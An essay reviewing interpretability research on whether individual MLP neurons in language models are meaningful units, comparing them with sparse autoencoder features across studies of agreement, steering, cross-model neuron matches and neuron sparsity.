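*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) argues for studying learned features instead of neurons, because the neuron is the network's most natural unit of computation but not a natural unit for human understanding. A human rater scored neurons and learned features from a small one-layer transformer on a rubric with a maximum of 14 points. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, while the learned features scored far higher.

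This difference is striking, but a small one-layer model is an unusual place to look for it because it lacks the middle layers, where Gurnee and colleagues found the neurons that seemed dedicated to one feature.

Autoencoders also have drawbacks. They never rebuild the original vector exactly, so part of the network's computation ends up in an error term that nobody can interpret. Arora and colleagues add that learned features suffer from splitting, where one concept breaks up into several narrower features, and absorption, where a general feature fails to activate on inputs that a more specific feature covers. For example, a feature for cities might not respond to "Paris" because Paris has its own feature. A ranking would then put the general feature too low. Each model also needs its own autoencoder, and following a model through training takes extra computation at every stage.

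Sparse autoencoders have been less useful in practice than many people hoped. *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering models and detecting concepts, tested several methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Prompting steered best, followed by finetuning, while simple methods such as the difference of means were best at detection. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. These results are evidence against autoencoder features, but they don't support using single neurons instead, because the difference of means in such work is a direction across all the coordinates of a layer.

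### A direct comparison on subject–verb agreement

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with autoencoder features in Llama-3.1-8B, using four kinds of sentence in which the verb has to agree with the subject, such as "The secretaries near the cars have". For each kind, they ranked units on 300 pairs of sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, then tested the top k units on 40 new pairs.

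Their test of sufficiency replaces every unit outside the chosen set with its mean and computes

faithfulness = (m(set) − m(none)) / (m(intact) − m(none))

where m is the average difference between the logits of the correct and the incorrect verb. "Set" means that only the chosen units work normally, and "none" means that none of the units under study do. If the difference is 4 in the intact model, 0 with none of the units and 3.8 with the chosen set, faithfulness is 0.95. They also ablated the chosen set and left the rest intact, which should bring the same fraction close to 0.

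Arora and colleagues attribute the large advantage of autoencoder features over neurons in earlier comparisons to two choices. Those studies used the coordinates of the MLP block's output, after the output weights have mixed the neurons together. Using the MLP neurons themselves made the sets about 100 times smaller. The studies also scored neurons by integrated gradients, and switching to RelP closed the rest of the gap. About 200 MLP neurons then gave nearly perfect scores on both tests, making the neuron sets as sparse as the sets of autoencoder features.

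The same neuron at two positions in a sentence counted as two units, so the number of different neurons may be even lower. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons at each position.

This result is convincing for agreement. It also held when the ranking used no matched pairs, and experiments on two Gemma models supported it. But agreement is an easy case for neurons, since even LSTMs stored grammatical number over a distance in one or two units. The comparison also depends on the autoencoders, and better ones might need fewer features. Those used here came from a published collection, and each had eight times as many features as the vectors had dimensions.

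Arora and colleagues then tried a task with an intermediate step: "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. They found 257 neurons with high attribution scores and picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed especially meaningful. The 23 fell into six groups, including neurons related to Texas and neurons that promote saying a capital. An earlier study had found the same six groups using learned features in a different model.

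The resemblance is less surprising because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and could look for the categories they expected. The interventions are better evidence. The researchers multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4, chosen separately for each group. This changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for the concept of a state, five of the six in total. Suppressing the Texas group made the model output the capital of another state.

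The best result concerns a single neuron in layer 23, which had the highest score among those that promote saying a capital. Varying its activation between zero and twice its normal value was enough to switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 questions about different cities. One neuron can therefore control a reasoning step across many questions, and finding it did not require training a second network.

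### Whether neurons can be described

A set of neurons can control a task even if nobody understands the individual neurons. Cammarata's essay argues most boldly that people can understand them, and it extends the argument from the retrained InceptionV1 to language models. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles have one main function, often with smaller related ones. About 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

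Every neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative. If a neuron's positive pole detects ships and its negative pole detects taxes, each pole has a single function, but ablating the neuron affects both. Anyone who uses the 90 percent figure to justify ranking neurons should therefore rank the poles separately and ablate only activations of one sign at a time.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a single function. Cammarata attributes most apparent mixtures of functions to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new functions from old ones during training. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might well call it polysemantic.

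A determined reader can find a link between almost any two things, which is a problem for this explanation. Following a neuron through training is a much better test than looking for links afterwards, because it can reveal whether the later use grew out of the earlier one. Cammarata says this pattern held in every case examined, but warns that the percentages are not precise because they change with how weak activations are treated.

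Tigges and colleagues, who work with Cammarata at the interpretability company Goodfire, tested descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by what those descriptions predict. For each neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive it on different inputs and which later neurons use its output, then grouped the inputs into "modes" by these connections. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect.

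AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A judge model that saw only a description had to do three things:

- **Detection.** It decided whether a neuron would activate on a given passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** It predicted the neuron's activation word by word where the neuron was strongly active. Putting these predictions in place of the real activations repaired 73 percent of the damage from ablating the neuron, measured against the most that could have been repaired.
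- **Writing.** It wrote new text to activate the neuron, and this text produced stronger activations than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens.

The 95 percent figure is the least impressive of these results, because random text is easy to rule out. A neuron that responds to Colorado would pass even if it were described as "American places". Using texts about Utah or Wyoming instead would make the test harder. The simulation is more demanding, because a vague description would predict activity on the wrong words.

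All three tests concern strong activations. Tigges and colleagues report that neurons exert most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations, or below the 3rd for negative ones. In ResNet-50, by contrast, Oikarinen and Weng found that the inputs that activate a channel most strongly accounted for only a minor part of its effect. If the difference is real, describing a neuron by the inputs that activate it most strongly is more justified in this language model than in ResNet-50.

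### What a neuron adds to the stream

Shone and Dunlap, working as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at the outputs of neurons. If an MLP neuron served several unrelated features, as in the example with four neurons, its output vector would push the model towards all of them whenever the neuron was active.

The vectors were read with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a fixed rule for translating a vector in the middle of the network into the words it tends to promote. The rule comes from averaging a Jacobian over many texts. A Jacobian is a table of gradients, here of the model's later activity with respect to each coordinate of an earlier layer. In about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

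One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why the output matters. It adds "John" to the output both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks like a mixture of computer security and religion if judged by its inputs, but its effect on the output is simple. An automatic description of when it activates did not mention the name.

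The same neuron also shows a risk in ranking neurons by concept. It could score well in a search for religion neurons, yet ablating it could damage the answer about passwords. A neuron may have a single function that does not match any concept on the researcher's list.

The 1 percent figure depends on how accurate the lens is. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that some positions in the text contribute very noisy gradients, which corrupt the average, and propose a version of the lens that filters them out. A lens that reads out words could also miss a second contribution that doesn't correspond to an obvious word, such as one that only affects how later layers use attention.

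Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This answers the objection that each layer represents information in its own way. It also helps when ranking neurons from several layers together, because two neurons with similar output vectors probably do similar things even if they are ten layers apart.

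In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested the practical value of neurons. They chose the neurons without labelled examples, using each neuron's description, its strongest inputs and the readings of the lens.

| Use | Compared with | Result for neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting harmful text | Keyword or similarity search | Generally better |
| Detecting harmful text | Classifiers trained on labelled examples | Usually worse |
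| Steering a model | Trained methods | About as good |

A classifier is therefore the better choice for a researcher who has labels and only needs detection. Neurons are a good option when there are no labels, or when comparing two versions of a model. A finetuned model keeps the neurons of the original, so Shone and Dunlap could compare them one by one. This helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had trained into the model and hidden.

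All these results depend on the texts used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues, in reply to Goodfire, that an explanation is most valuable where the model's behaviour is new or unexpected. It suggests testing the descriptions on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, on gibberish, on system prompts and on attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Bolukbasi raised the same worry, and 95 percent accuracy on ordinary text does not remove it. Still, there is now evidence, which there wasn't in 2023, that most MLP neurons in current models have a describable main job, at least when they are strongly active on ordinary text.

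### Neurons that recur in other models

Dalvi and colleagues ranked LSTM neurons by whether separately trained networks contained similar ones. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to transformers with up to 30 billion parameters.

They ran two models on the same ten million or so tokens and computed the correlation between every MLP neuron in one and every MLP neuron in the other. They counted two neurons as a match, or "Rosetta Neurons", if each was the other's closest counterpart. The number of matches grew with the size of the models, roughly as

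matches ∝ (number of neurons)^α, with α between 0.5 and 0.7

At an α of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about 10 times as many matches, so the share of its neurons that match is about a fifth as large. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend. Image models followed the same pattern.

The count may be too low for models with gated neurons, such as Qwen-2.5, because the method detects only positive correlations and a gated neuron's sign is arbitrary.

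Dravid and colleagues then measured how selective the neurons were by comparing each neuron's output vector with the vector for every word in the vocabulary. The kurtosis of these similarities is high for a neuron that promotes a few specific words, and close to a bell curve's for one that affects all words to a similar degree. The matched neurons became more selective as models grew, while the average kurtosis of the others stayed close to a bell curve's.

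This seems to contradict Cammarata, since the unmatched neurons are a growing majority. But a neuron can have one clear function without promoting particular words, for example if it only passes information to later layers. The evidence from images is harder to reconcile with Cammarata. A vision-language model judged whether the 20 images that most activated each neuron shared a single visual feature. As the studied models got larger, it found a shared feature more often for matched neurons and less often for the others.

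To explain the pattern, Dravid and colleagues suppose that a network distributes a limited budget of "isolation" among its features. Feature r has importance w_r, which falls off as r^(−β), and isolation s_r, which is high if some neuron represents that feature and little else. The network maximises

Σ w_r × log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN

where N is the number of neurons and κ is a constant. The logarithm means that isolating a feature further brings less and less benefit. The best solution isolates the most important features and leaves the rest in superposition, and the number of well-isolated features grows as N^(1/β). The observed exponents correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2. The account is neat, but it assumes superposition from the start, so its fit to the curves is not independent evidence that superposition occurs.

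Dravid and colleagues took two neurons that both activate on JavaScript, one with a counterpart in another model and one without, and used each to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection of code in several languages. The matched neuron achieved an F1 score of 0.98. The unmatched one scored 0.09, barely above chance (0.06), apparently because it responds to web programming in general. Both could look like JavaScript neurons in a list of their top activations. This is only one pair of neurons, but checking whether a highly ranked neuron has a counterpart in another model takes little compute and helps identify the more dependable ones.

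### How many neurons one input needs

The best-known evidence that few neurons matter on any one input comes from a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues studied also has a shared expert, which processes every token.

Keeping the 320 most strongly active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and setting the other 92.2 percent to zero caused the 2.9 percent rise in loss mentioned earlier. If the loss was 2.0 to begin with, that rise would increase perplexity by about 6 percent, which is modest but not negligible.

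inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that this leaves the shared expert untouched. Once the shared expert is included, the same rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together, instead of sparing the shared expert, brings the number down to 12 percent for the same rise in loss.

The reply then measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to keep the rise in loss within 2.9 percent. The models ranged from 270 million to 35 billion parameters, and 17 were dense, meaning they have no experts. In all four dense families, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent.

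| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Both sides can therefore point to a real trend. The share matters for speeding up a model by skipping neurons, but the number is more relevant to reading what the model is doing, because nobody can read 286,000 neurons for every token.

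These numbers are probably too high. The rule keeps the neurons with the largest activations, but the scale of a gated neuron's activation is arbitrary, so a neuron with a large effect can fall below the cut-off. Multiplying each activation by the length of the neuron's output vector removes the dependence on scale, and ranking by this product might preserve the loss with fewer neurons. A gradient-based score might need even fewer. The trends are more reliable than the figures themselves, which are best read as upper limits.

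The reply also questions how selective the neurons in experts are. If a router sent every legal text to the same expert, each neuron in that expert would seem to specialise in law because it received nothing else. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective within these groups as within the router's, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting.

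This may not apply to Goodfire's main results. The check did not include Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity, and Cammarata's 90 percent comes from Qwen3-32B, a dense model without a router. Anyone who ranks neurons in a mixture-of-experts model still has to decide how to treat tokens that never reach a neuron. Counting them as zeros makes the neuron look selective for whatever the router sends it, while leaving them out means comparing neurons on different texts.

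The connections between neurons appear to be sparse as well. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, asked how many earlier units determine whether a given MLP neuron activates. They scored each earlier unit s by

relevance = (w · u_s)² × Var(c_s)

where w is the list of the neuron's input weights, u_s is the vector that unit s adds to the stream, and c_s is that unit's activation after normalisation. A unit scores high if it writes in a direction that the neuron reads and if its activation varies a lot. In GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models, replacing all but a small set of earlier units with their averages preserved the neuron's activation closely. Doing this for the neurons of all layers at once left perplexity largely unchanged, as long as the sets were not too small.

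This makes neurons more promising units for tracing a computation backwards, since one can follow a few strong connections from each. Each neuron's set of connections is also the same for every input, which makes the result stronger than sparsity of activations alone.

### How many neurons a task needs

A task may use many neurons even if only a small share are active on each token, because the next token may use different ones. Arora and colleagues' agreement sets are direct evidence that some tasks need few neurons, but the researchers chose the task. Shilov and colleagues avoided choosing a task by looking for groups of neurons that recur across ten million ordinary prompts.

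They connected two neurons if both had high attribution scores on the same prompts more often than their separate frequencies would predict. An algorithm then divided the network into "communities" of at most 128 neurons. To check the scores, they looked for the neurons that an earlier study had linked to arithmetic, and found 61 to 93 percent of them among the top 40 in the relevant layer, depending on the kind of problem.

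A community explained a prompt if the prediction failed when the community was ablated but stayed the same when almost everything else in the same layers was ablated. Ablating those layers entirely also had to change the prediction, because otherwise the second result would not show that the community mattered.

| Requirement | Share of new prompts explained |
|---|---|
| At least one layer | 10.3% |
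| At least four layers | 8.7% |
| At least twelve layers | 3.3% |
| At least one layer, at most 16 neurons | 6.7% |

By the loosest standard, a prompt counts as explained if a community accounts for the contribution of just one layer out of 30. The communities explained about 10 percent of prompts by this standard, compared with 3 percent for random groups, so they clearly capture something, but most prompts remain unexplained.

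Shilov and colleagues caution that their method misses some groups because it considers only the last position of each prompt, and each run assigns a neuron to only one community. The true share could be considerably higher than 10.3 percent.

A language model sorted the communities by function, although its labels may be inaccurate. Common phrases such as "make up" accounted for 42.3 percent of the communities, and suppressing a particular token accounted for another 19.5 percent. Grammar accounted for only 2.9 percent of communities but 15.3 percent of the explained prompts, since a few grammatical rules apply widely. Retrieval and computation, which include arithmetic, accounted for 3.7 percent of communities and 2.9 percent of those prompts. So small groups mostly handle narrow operations that recur in the same form. Shilov and colleagues speculate that frequent operations with exact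 answers are worth dedicating neurons to, because this protects the operations from interference.

Small groups also differ in how much they depend on individual neurons. The six neurons for "an" are redundant, although keeping only the one in layer 14 recovers most of the effect. But in a group that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing one neuron drastically changes the prediction.

Factual knowledge is a harder case because, as Shone and Dunlap found, making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, unlike in superposition, where a single neuron mixes unrelated concepts. For instance, if one neuron promotes Irish places and another promotes capitals, both support "Dublin". By combining neurons this way, a model can store many more facts than it has neurons.

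A fact can be distributed over many neurons and still be readable from each of them, though the older debate tended to merge these two ideas. This helps people interpret a model, but it is a problem for those who want a short ranking of neurons. The neuron for capitals, for example, is used for every country, so ablating the top neurons for one fact will damage others.

The evidence supports small sets of neurons for agreement, fixed phrases and similar operations, but not for tasks in general. Induction in GPT-2 and the response to narrative, for example, involved sets of a thousand neurons or more. MLP neurons are still a sensible place to start, since using them requires no second network and leaves no error term. If ablating even a long list of top neurons does no more damage than ablating random ones, it is worth repeating the test by removing a direction across the whole layer, such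 as the difference of class means. A large effect would suggest that the task depends on a mixture of neurons that no ranking of single neurons will find.
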